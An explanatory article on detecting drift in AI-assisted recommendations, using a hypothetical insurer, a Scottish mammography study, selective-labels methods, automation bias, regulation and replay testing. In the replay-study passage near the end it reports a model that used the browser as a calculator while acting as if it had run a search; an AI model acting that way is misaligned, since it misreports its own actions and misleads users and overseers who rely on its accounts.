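# Detecting Drift in AI-Assisted Recommendations Against an Established Baseline

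## What it means for recommendations to drift

Many organisations use an AI model to recommend what to do in individual cases and leave the decision to a person. A hospital may use one to suggest which patients to call back for tests, and a bank may use one to suggest which loans to grant. The recommendations can shift after the organisation has tested and deployed the system, because the cases or the system have changed. This shift is usually called drift. To detect it, the organisation needs to compare later recommendations with a baseline, which records earlier cases, their agreed answers and how the system performed on them.

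In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found that common terminology was only beginning to form. For checking recommendations, drift is best defined as a lasting change in the recommendations, or in how well they fit the cases, beyond the system's ordinary variation.

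### From the case to the outcome

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI assistant that reads each home-insurance claim and recommends that a claims handler pay, investigate or refuse it. Out of every 1,000 claims, the assistant recommends paying 700, investigating 200 and refusing 100. The handler then decides, and the outcome comes later, when the claimant accepts the money or appeals, or an investigator finds that a pipe reported as burst was intact.

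A change can enter at any point along this chain. A hard winter may bring in different claims, or the supplier may replace the model with a newer one. Handlers who have seen the assistant be right for a year may stop opening the files and accept refusals they would once have queried. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on called this "interpretive drift", meaning that people change their behaviour through using the system. An ombudsman may also start to overturn refusals that used to stand. The handlers' new habit leaves the assistant's 70, 20 and 10 per cent split unchanged, but claimants receive less money, so an insurer that counted only payments would mistakenly blame the assistant.

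Steady percentages are weak evidence that recommendations haven't drifted. If the assistant starts refusing 50 honest claims it used to pass, and passing 50 fraudulent ones it used to refuse, the split is still 70, 20 and 10. So the definition of drift has to include how well recommendations fit the cases, as well as the recommendations themselves.

### Three statistical kinds, and a fourth

Statisticians classify drift by what has changed in the data. X is the information the system receives about a case, and y is the correct answer, such as whether a patient has the disease. P(X) is the mix of incoming cases, P(y) is how common each correct answer is, and P(y|X) is how likely each answer is for a case with given features. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) set out definitions in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, on behalf of an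 expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA.

Covariate drift is a change in P(X). The group's hypothetical case is a model that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech. It was trained on native English speakers from one region, and in national use it flagged healthy people with other accents as impaired. Target drift is a change in P(y). The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, altered how common pneumonia was, which disrupted models trained on data from earlier years. Concept drift is a change in P(y|X). When a new guideline moves the threshold for HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, a patient with the same reading as last year can get a different diagnosis.

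These kinds of drift overlap because P(y) is the sum of P(y|X) × P(X) over all values of X, so a change in the mix of cases will usually change the frequency of the answers too. In the group's example, COVID-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and changed how often an infection led to death, so it could produce both target drift and concept drift.

A fall in accuracy does not identify its cause, because different kinds of drift can produce the same fall. Suppose the claims assistant is right on 95 per cent of simple claims and 70 per cent of complicated ones. If 80 of every 100 claims are simple, its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. If the mix shifts to half and half, covariate drift lowers accuracy to 82.5 per cent, though the assistant treats every claim as it did before. If the two groups were honest and fraudulent claims instead, the same shift would be target drift. If the original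 mix stays the same but new policy wording makes one in twelve of the formerly right recommendations wrong, accuracy also falls from 90 to 82.5 per cent, this time through concept drift. Drift can also occur without changing accuracy. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that covariate drift can push more patients over a treatment threshold while the model still ranks them correctly, so the number of people treated changes but accuracy may not.

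All three definitions concern the data, and regulators have tended to follow them. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, for example, tells insurers in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) that it may ask how they evaluate "model drift", which it defines as a decay in performance arising from differences between the training data and the data in use. This definition suits a model that an insurer has trained once and left unchanged, but it omits the case where the claims stay the same and the assistant changes. In metrology, "drift" refers to the equivalent of this omitted case. JCGM's *4.21 instrumental drift*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, limits the term to changes in the reading that come from the instrument and excludes changes in the quantity being measured.

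This fourth kind of drift is a change in P(r|X), where r is the recommendation, so the same case now gets a different recommendation. Rotalinti and colleagues classify one instance of it, a moved decision threshold, as concept drift, but the label fits badly because moving a threshold doesn't change the relation between a patient's features and the patient's disease. At the insurer, the four kinds might look like this.

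| What changes | At the insurer | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) | A hard winter triples the burst-pipe claims | The percentages move; any given claim is treated as before |
| P(y) | A fraud ring starts filing claims | More claims deserve refusal, and the assistant may or may not catch them |
| P(y given X) | New policy wording excludes flat roofs | None, until someone updates the assistant; advice to pay for flat roofs is now wrong |
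| P(r given X) | The supplier replaces the model | The same claim gets different advice |

The fourth kind of drift can be very large. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave successive versions of commercial models the same research papers and instructions and asked for a reviewer's rating. On 183 randomly drawn conference submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 placed 62 per cent on the accept side, and Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, placed 10 per cent. The newer version moved 95 papers from the accept side to the reject side and none the other way. On a smaller sample of 24 papers, human reviewers came down on the accept side in 31 per cent of their reviews, against 82 per cent for the older version and 12 per cent for the newer. The change is therefore not clearly a deterioration, since the advice went from far more lenient than the humans to a good deal harsher.

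Guo chose the versions and knew when they changed, but a customer may not know. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), suppliers alter model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the customer's connection to the model stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests.

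Recommendations can drift even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to keep answers short. The effect of an edit can also depend on the model. In Guo's experiment, replacing the client program's standing instructions with a single line cut the share of papers that Opus 4.6 accepted from 82 to 57 per cent but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. Drift can also come from the documents an assistant consults, such as an outdated copy of the policy wording.

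### The mammography case

An example from breast screening in north-east Scotland shows how hard it can be to tell whether "the cases" have changed. Researchers ran a commercial AI model on mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019. The model gave each set of images a score between 0 and 1, and recommended recalling the woman for further tests if the score was at or above a cut-off. These recalls were hypothetical because the women had already received their results.

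The supplier's preset cut-off would have recalled 47.7 per cent of the women, compared with the 5.0 per cent the screening service had actually recalled. The supplier then worked out a higher cut-off from local data. With that in place, the recall rate jumped on a different date for each of four mammography machines, although nobody had updated the AI model during the study. The researchers found the explanation in the image files: each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Monthly recall rates rose roughly threefold, from between 8.3 and 13.2 per cent before the upgrade to between 23.8 and 38.6 per cent after it.

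The human readers' performance did not worsen after the upgrade. The first reader's monthly recall rate went from a range of 3.8 to 6.9 per cent to a range of 2.5 to 7.9 per cent, and that reader caught a slightly larger share of the cancers. The remedy was to use a separate cut-off for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. On the test data, this lowered the model's overall recall rate to 13.0 per cent, and the model would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening, compared with 261 for the first reader.

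Rotalinti and colleagues class the episode as covariate drift, which is right if X means the image. Nothing suggests that the women themselves had changed. An organisation that monitored only its patients' ages and medical histories would have seen a stable population, an unchanged model and a recall rate three times too high. The claims assistant could have the same problem if, for example, an update to the insurer's phone app began compressing claimants' photographs. The study covers one product in one region, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the mechanism is general because the model receives a record of the case, and that record can change even when the case does not.

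### Noise, constant error and justified change

Language models often give different answers to the same question. Some researchers also call this drift; *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses the word for differences among 20 or 30 runs of one model. For an organisation checking recommendations, "random variation" is a better term, because these differences occur even when nothing has changed. In a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, answers from the same version differed 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time.

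Guo's re-runs show how different ordinary variation and drift can look. When one Gemini version rated 24 papers a second time, two moved up across the acceptance line and three moved down. When a later Gemini version rated them, 17 moved down and none moved up. Few real cases will be so clear. Anthropic's engineers, for example, at first found complaints about their coding tool hard to distinguish from ordinary user feedback. An organisation has to measure its own system's ordinary variation before it can set an alarm for drift.

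It seems sensible to call a change "lasting" if it would continue until someone intervened. By that test, Anthropic's three changes were lasting, even though the company reversed them after periods of between four days and about five weeks.

A constant error differs from drift because it stays the same over time. If the assistant has undervalued water damage since its first day, comparing its recent recommendations with its earlier ones will not reveal the error. The preset cut-off in the Scottish study was a constant error, since it caused far too many women to be recalled even before the first software upgrade. Such an error can be detected only by comparing the recommendations with a standard for what they should have been.

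Some changes in recommendations are correct. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring change between consecutive versions of a system as the probability that a request drawn from a fixed test set gets a different type of outcome from the new version than from the old. In symbols, D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)], where g is the type of outcome that a version selects for request x. A value above zero is not necessarily a failure, since the update may have improved the outcomes. The comparison shows which requests someone should review.

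Changes in the law make good tests for drift. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a notice of termination had to do so in writing, with a handwritten signature; from 1 January 2025 an email was enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a test question based on this amendment. A system that rejects an emailed objection from December 2024 and accepts one from February 2025 has changed its advice and is right both times. In another of the paper's questions, a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood sample from a drunk driver without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful then, although an amendment in August 2017 allowed it. If a system used to answer this question correctly and now calls the order lawful, it has drifted, even if its knowledge of the law is up to date. The date of the facts is therefore part of the case, and when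 the insurer changes its policy wording, the correct answers for old claims on file stay the same.

The opposite failure is harder to see, because the recommendations stay the same when they should have changed. Prior and colleagues put 115 questions to models whose training had ended before the relevant amendment. Without the statute's text, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40 per cent of them, which is worse than guessing, since most were effectively yes-or-no questions. It never gave fully correct reasoning and never declined to answer. When given the version of the statute in force on the date in question, it reached the right outcome on 83 per cent.

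A recently trained model may still apply outdated law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that three AI systems scored between 80 and 100 per cent on settled questions of Indian contract law, but between 50 and 70 per cent on ten cases about specific relief and its 2018 amendment, which was passed years before the newest of those systems existed. The sample is small, but the errors tended to follow the law as it stood before the amendment. Checking which provisions a system cites does not help either. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, includes 428 in which an amendment had changed the rule at issue. Models given the wrong version of the text answered less well than those given the right one, but cited the right sections almost as often.

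A system that keeps applying a repealed rule has drifted, because its advice no longer fits the cases, but it gets a perfect score of zero on *RADE*'s measure.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

Whether an organisation detects drift also depends on which past period it uses as its baseline. A frozen baseline is fixed at one date and changes only when someone decides to change it. A rolling baseline is recomputed from recent cases, so it follows gradual change.

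Suppose the claims assistant's refusal rate starts at 10 per cent and rises by half a percentage point a month. After a year it is 16 per cent, which is six points above a frozen baseline but only one point above the average of the previous three months, 15 per cent. If the rise continues, the gap from the rolling average will still be one point a year later. A rolling baseline is good for catching sudden breaks, such as the jump on each mammography machine, but it barely registers slow changes.

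The frozen baseline has the opposite weakness of going out of date. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents, requires an organisation to suspend its agent when the supplier releases a new model version, discard the stored baseline, and reinstate the agent only after a fresh validation has produced a new baseline. This is because the baseline consists of traces of the old model's reasoning, which may not be comparable with the new model's. Stored cases with agreed answers do not have that problem, and discarding them when the version changes would be a mistake. Guo could see the fall from 62 to 10 per cent only because both versions had rated the same papers.

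## What counts as a sound decision, and how it is recorded

Re-running stored cases shows whether the advice has changed, but to know whether it has got worse, someone must first decide what the right answer to each case was. An organisation can look at how the decision turned out, ask whether the decision-maker made proper use of what was known, or ask qualified people whether they agree with the decision. These tests usually give the same result, but two difficult claims at the hypothetical insurer show where their results differ.

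In one case, a householder with no earlier claims reports a burst pipe during a week of hard frost, and sends photographs and a plumber's invoice. The assistant recommends paying. The handler reads the file, confirms the job with the plumber by phone, and pays. Eight months later the police discover that the plumber has been selling invoices for work nobody did.

In the other case, the assistant recommends refusing a claim for a leaking kitchen pipe, citing an exclusion that the insurer had dropped from the policy a year before the leak. The handler refuses the claim without opening the file. The claimant never appeals, and later admits online to having deliberately loosened the joint.

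### Judging by the outcome

If the insurer judges decisions by their outcomes, paying the burst-pipe claim was a mistake and refusing the kitchen-leak claim was right. Neither verdict helps anyone handle the next claim. If the insurer then records "refuse" as the right answer to the burst-pipe claim, an assistant that starts refusing first-time claimants with good paperwork will match the baseline better than before.

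Outcomes are more useful when judged across many decisions. If 2 per cent of claims with paperwork this good are fraudulent, paying 1,000 of them will produce about 20 bad outcomes however carefully the handlers work. Chance alone would push the number above 30 only about once in a hundred times, so 60 would mean that something had changed. US bank supervisors use outcomes in roughly this way. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes an "outcomes analysis" that compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, and treats material errors or persistent deviations as possible grounds for adjusting the model.

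Even across many cases, the recorded outcome is often a proxy for what matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on labels in human-algorithm decision-making, gives the example of courts, which record whether a released defendant is arrested again or misses a hearing. An insurer uses a similar proxy if it counts every refusal that isn't appealed as correct, since some honest claimants give up. The paper also objects to the common assumption that decisions and outcomes are independent. In insurance, a letter announcing an investigation may scare a fraudster into withdrawing the claim, and the file then shows an investigation that found nothing.

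Often nobody collects the important outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and only three were evaluated on results such as deaths or readmissions.

### Judging by the process

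A process test counts the burst-pipe payment as sound and the kitchen-leak refusal as unsound, as most people surely would. The handler who paid the burst-pipe claim read the evidence, made the obvious check and applied the current policy, while the handler who refused the kitchen-leak claim did none of this.

The test must define what counts as "known". A workable rule is to count whatever the decider had or could have found with reasonable effort on the day. A handler who never opened the file is therefore still judged on what it contained. The rule also counts what a phone call to the plumber would have revealed, but not what a police operation uncovered eight months later.

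A careful process can still produce the wrong decision every time. If the insurer's manual requires handlers to price repairs from a five-year-old list, they will underpay claimants even when they document every step properly, and the error will show up only in builders' bills and successful appeals. Good paperwork is also easier to produce than careful thought. A language model can write equally plausible rationales for paying a claim and for refusing it, so a reviewer who grades the rationale may learn little about how the recommendation came about.

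The sources are a more reliable basis for review, because a reviewer can check that the cited policy wording exists, applied on the date of the leak and supports the advice. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) lists the ability to trace sources among the controls that hospitals should place on generative AI, along with version management and human verification. The reviewer also has to read the text, since the Thai legal benchmark showed that a correct citation is not enough.

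### Judging by agreement

The insurer could instead give each file to several experienced handlers and ask what they would do. If they see only what was in the file on the day of the decision, they will probably pay the burst-pipe claim and reject the reason given for refusing the kitchen-leak claim. If they also know how each claim turned out, they may well find the plumber's letterhead suspicious when they otherwise would not have. Reviewers therefore should not be told the outcome.

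*Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is a trial protocol for an AI system that answers heart patients' questions. Each week, two clinical experts independently review a random 20 per cent of the answers for accuracy, completeness, safety and clarity. A third, more senior clinician settles disagreements. The protocol requires a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.80 between the two experts.

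Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. With p_o for the share of cases on which they agree and p_e for the share expected by chance, it is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The correction for chance agreement matters a good deal when one answer is much more common than the others. If two reviewers at the insurer ignored the files and chose pay, investigate or refuse at random in the usual proportions of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, they would still agree on 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54 per cent of claims. Agreement on 80 per cent of claims therefore gives a kappa of only 0.57. To reach 0.80, the reviewers would have to agree on about 91 per cent.

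A high kappa shows that the reviewers agree with each other, but they could all be making the same mistakes. Handlers who all trained under the same manager may share that manager's suspicion of claims from rented flats. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve calls for "effective challenge" of models by people with the expertise to criticise them, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get something changed. Independence is hard to achieve here because the people best qualified to judge claims usually learned the job in the same office.

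For a drift baseline, the best definition of a sound decision seems to combine process and agreement. Under this definition, a decision is sound if qualified reviewers reach it independently, using the information available on the day and the rules then in force. Where reviewers split between paying and investigating, both answers belong in the agreed range. A label defined this way also stays fixed, whereas one based on the outcome arrives late and can change when the police make an arrest. Changes in the baseline make it harder to detect drift in the recommendations.

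Outcomes then provide a check on the reviewers. If the claims they agreed to pay turn out to be fraudulent twice as often as they expected, their judgement needs attention, regardless of their kappa. The bank guidance suggests something similar for models whose design relies heavily on expert judgement.

### What the record has to hold

These tests can be applied later only if someone kept the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and governance problems in those fields, recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, the clinician's interpretation where the output affects care, and any deviation that matters for safety. The stated aim is to let someone reconstruct the case, not to accumulate documents in case of a lawsuit. For detecting drift, the record also needs the sources the model consulted, the outcome,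 and the origin of the label.

| What the record holds | What nobody can reconstruct without it |
|---|---|
| The input, exactly as the model received it | Whether the case was unusual, or something altered it on the way in |
| The documents retrieved, in the version used | Whether bad advice came from the model or from an outdated source |
| The model version, prompt version and settings | Which system gave the advice, and so whether a shift began with an update |
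| The full recommendation | What the assistant advised, as distinct from what the person did |
| The person's action and reason | Whether the person disagreed with the advice or knew something outside the file |
| The later outcome and its date | Whether this way of deciding works across many cases |
| Who judged the case sound, when, and from what information | Whether the label rests on the file, on hindsight or on the AI's own advice |

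The first row is easy to get wrong. For example, an insurer may store the claimant's original photographs although the assistant received smaller, compressed copies. The researchers in the Scottish mammography study needed the image files themselves to explain the jumps in recall rates.

The record also needs the text of each retrieved document, or a version number and an archive that keeps the old text, because a linked page may have changed since the recommendation. A model can also change while its name stays the same, so the record needs the exact time of each recommendation. Someone can then match a shift in the recommendations to a change that the supplier discloses later.

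"Overrode: disagree" is nearly useless as a reason. "Overrode: claimant's neighbour confirmed the flood by phone" shows that the handler had a fact the assistant lacked, so the override isn't evidence against the advice. "Overrode: exclusion no longer in policy" points to an error that may affect hundreds of other claims.

The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* include describing who decided on the labels and how they produced them, and flagging any label that depended on individual discretion or on a stand-in, such as the cost of a patient's care used as a measure of need. The insurer should also record whether the reviewer had seen the assistant's advice, for reasons explained below.

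Keeping these records together is difficult because the prompt may be in one system, the retrieved documents in another and the handler's decision in a third. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants complained about logging across such distributed systems. Using the same case number for a claim in every system solves part of the problem, provided someone sets this up before the first claim arrives. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent, which matters if it wants outside reviewers or the supplier to look at its cases.

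### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a complete record of what happened doesn't show what would have happened under a different decision. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as the example. A court learns whether a defendant turns up for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, because the judge chose them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation, among other fields.

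In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes being a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system would make better decisions than its loan officers had made on past applications. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right. But when an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment data because the loan was never made.

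Selective labels can make harmful drift look like progress. Suppose a bank approves 600 of every 1,000 applications and 30 of those borrowers default, a rate of 5 per cent. The assistant then becomes stricter, the officers follow its recommendations, and the bank refuses another 100 people, 10 of whom would have defaulted. The default rate falls to 4 per cent, with 20 defaults on 500 loans, but the outcome data don't include the 90 people refused who would have repaid.

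How much the missing outcomes matter can be calculated. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that scores an AI system by the cost of its mistakes and compares it with the officers. Let a bad loan cost 1 and a wrongful refusal cost ℓ. The only cases in doubt are those where the officer refused (D = 1) and the AI would have approved (A = 0). Without further assumptions, the distance between the best and the worst possible result for the AI is

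(1 + ℓ) × Pr(D = 1, A = 0).

Suppose there are 100 such applicants in every 1,000 and the two kinds of mistake count equally, so that ℓ = 1. The AI makes 100 more mistakes on these applicants than the officers did if all of them would have defaulted, and 100 fewer if all would have repaid. The difference between the AI and the officers is therefore uncertain by a range of 200 mistakes per 1,000 applications, or 0.2. Collecting another million applications decided in the same way will not narrow that range.

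Giving extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones can help only if officers approved some applicants of every kind. If they always refuse people without a fixed address, there are no approved applicants like them to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail in this situation, even when the record contains everything the officers knew.

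An officer who has met the applicant may have noticed something that never reached the file, so two applicants who look identical on record may differ in the way that led the officer to refuse one of them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in this situation the data generally yield a range for the algorithm's performance. Getting a single figure requires assuming that officers had no such private information and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

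De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling the gap with the experts' own decisions. When experts consistently refuse a certain kind of case, their refusal can stand in for the unseen outcome, so the agreement test is used where the outcome test has no data. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related method on simulated decisions, varying the biases that the experts shared. Combining expert decisions with observed outcomes gave the best results in every simulation except the one designed to make the method fail. An organisation can't easily tell from its own records whether that exception applies to it, because shared bias and expertise can both produce the same consistent decisions.

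A randomised trial provides more information, because the missing outcomes largely cancel out. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications to officers who see the assistant's advice and 1,000 to officers who don't. The officers without advice approve 600, of which 50 default, and those with advice approve 650, of which 60 default. The advice led to 10 more bad loans and 40 more good ones. Both groups of applicants contain about the same number of people who would repay, so 40 more good loans means 40 fewer wrongful refusals. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the officers made 30 fewer mistakes with the advice, and the bank can work this out without knowing whether any refused applicant would have repaid. The calculation assumes that repayment depends on whether a person gets the loan and not on how the bank reached its decision. The result applies only to officers using the assistant.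 For the assistant deciding alone, the trial still gives only a range, though a narrower one.

### Advice that confirms itself

Handlers' decisions are available at once for every case, even when outcomes are missing. But handlers see the advice before they decide, so their acceptance of a recommendation is not independent evidence that it is sound. People tend to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them, which is known as automation bias. If handlers accept 95 per cent of the recommendations, the share that is sound may therefore be lower.

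Dratsch and colleagues measured it in a 2023 experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, with a suggested rating beside each one. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

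| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't translate directly into hospital practice. The AI was simulated, and the drop is measured against accuracy with correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm of bad advice relative to no advice. Still, even the most experienced readers got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy below baseline. It adds that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check, and that showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help and can increase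 trust in wrong advice.

The effect on a drift baseline can be severe. Suppose the claims assistant is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 claims, and handlers who read every file catch 80 of those errors. If they never override good advice, the record shows 92 per cent agreement. A year later the assistant is wrong on 200 of every 1,000 claims, but the handlers have come to trust it and catch only 40 of those errors. Agreement has risen to 96 per cent, so the record looks better even though the assistant's error rate has doubled.

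Acceptance alone should therefore never be used to label a decision sound. The cleanest comparison comes from decisions that people made without seeing the advice. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes "silent deployment", in which the system runs on live cases and logs its outputs without showing them to decision-makers. An insurer could do this for a few months before launch and keep those cases for its baseline. After launch, it could continue to hide the recommendation for a small random share of claims until the handler has entered a decision. Handlers would lose some of the assistant's help on those claims, and the selective labels problem would remain, since the outcome still depends on what the handler chose.

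Better working conditions may also make ordinary decisions more informative. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* argues that a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. A handler with four minutes per claim doesn't have enough time to assess the outputs, so their click on "accept" should carry little weight as evidence.

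### What organisations are asked to do, and what they do

Rao and colleagues' report draws on workshops held in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Others wanted thresholds for how far a system may deviate before someone reviews or corrects it, and complained about the lack of good datasets with known right answers. One said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. The report also draws on 87 papers, and according to one of them, the correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. This evidence shows what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't come from a survey, so we can't use it to estimate how many organisations lack a baseline.

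Healthcare research has reached a similar point. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers no longer need to argue for monitoring, but still need to work out which metrics should trigger action and how to audit a system when the right answers arrive late or for only a few cases.

Banks have the longest tradition of written guidance on this subject. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the narrower SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes ongoing monitoring, comparison with real outcomes and performance thresholds that each bank sets, and it extends these practices to models bought from suppliers who may not reveal the code. It states that it is not enforceable, though supervisors may still act where poor model management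 leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls these systems need. Oddly, the guidance therefore covers a statistical formula that estimates an applicant's chance of default but not a language model that reads the same application and recommends refusing it, even though the language model's recommendations may be harder to check and more likely to shift without notice.

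The European Union, by contrast, has written binding duties into its AI Act. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that the Act places obligations on both the providers who put a system on the market and the deployers who use it. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, providers must build in automatic logging and run a post-market monitoring system, which collects performance data after sale. Deployers of these systems must monitor them in use and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Keeping logs for six months may satisfy the law but still be too short to detect drift, since the burst-pipe fraud in the example took eight months to surface.

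The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the handling of home-insurance claims. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The August 2026 date in older compliance guides may therefore be out of date.

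Evidence on what organisations do is thin, and most of it comes from hospitals. According to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare*, a 2025 study led by Paige Nong found that about 65 per cent of US hospitals had adopted AI-assisted predictive tools. Two-thirds of those had assessed the tools' accuracy, and fewer had checked for bias. Roughly one US hospital in five was therefore using a predictive tool whose accuracy it had not assessed.

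*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. This finding doesn't support Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. The article doesn't identify the review, 12 studies are few, and a paper about building and launching a system may not mention who checks it afterwards.

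## Choosing the reference cases

An organisation can compare versions of its own system the way Guo compared commercial models, by giving each version the same cases. In this method, usually called replay, the organisation keeps a reference set of past cases with agreed answers, periodically runs them through the current system, and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.

### What replay can and cannot show

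Suppose the claims assistant refused 10 per cent of claims in October and 14 per cent in January. The assistant may have become stricter, or the January claims may have been weaker. If the insurer replays 200 October claims and gets the same answers as in October, the assistant probably treats claims as it did before, and the rise is due to a change in the claims. If 12 of the replayed claims change from pay to refuse, and that exceeds the assistant's ordinary variation, the assistant or the software around it has changed.

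Replaying stored cases can't reveal changes that those cases don't contain. If the insurer's app starts compressing photographs in November, the claims stored in October will still have sharp photographs, and none of them will be for a heating system that came onto the market at Christmas. Replay also can't show that handlers have stopped opening files, because handlers never see the replayed claims. Live traffic includes all of these changes, though the right answers may arrive late or never. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of cases and fresh ones that reflect how requests have shifted.

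Replay also has to reproduce the whole system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took stored ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the counts with those after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies in replay and 35.2 in live use. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. So the insurer should send each stored claim through the same instructions, document search and settings as a live one, with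 the policy wording that applied on the claim's date.

### Ways to fill the set

A random sample of past claims is the natural starting point, because the share of changed answers in the sample estimates the share in all traffic. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from random conversations with forecasts from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at types of misbehaviour that became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 and for which both methods gave a forecast. The forecasts from random conversations were right about the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those from the prompts. But over all 20 categories, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

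That study analysed about 1.3 million conversations. An insurer that needs experts to agree on every answer might manage 200 claims, and a random sample of that size leaves large gaps. If a stratum, meaning a defined subgroup of cases, makes up a share s of traffic, the chance that n random cases include none of it is

(1 − s)ⁿ.

Say claims for flat roofs make up 0.5 per cent of traffic. The chance that a reference set of 200 cases includes none is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it includes none, the assistant could start refusing every flat-roof claim without changing any answer in the set. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the insurer would need about 600 cases.

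A similar calculation shows how little a clean result proves. If the true share of changed answers is p, the chance of seeing no change in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

For 200 cases this limit is about 1.5 per cent. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year could replay 200 of them, find no change, and still be giving different advice on 750 claims a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 cases.

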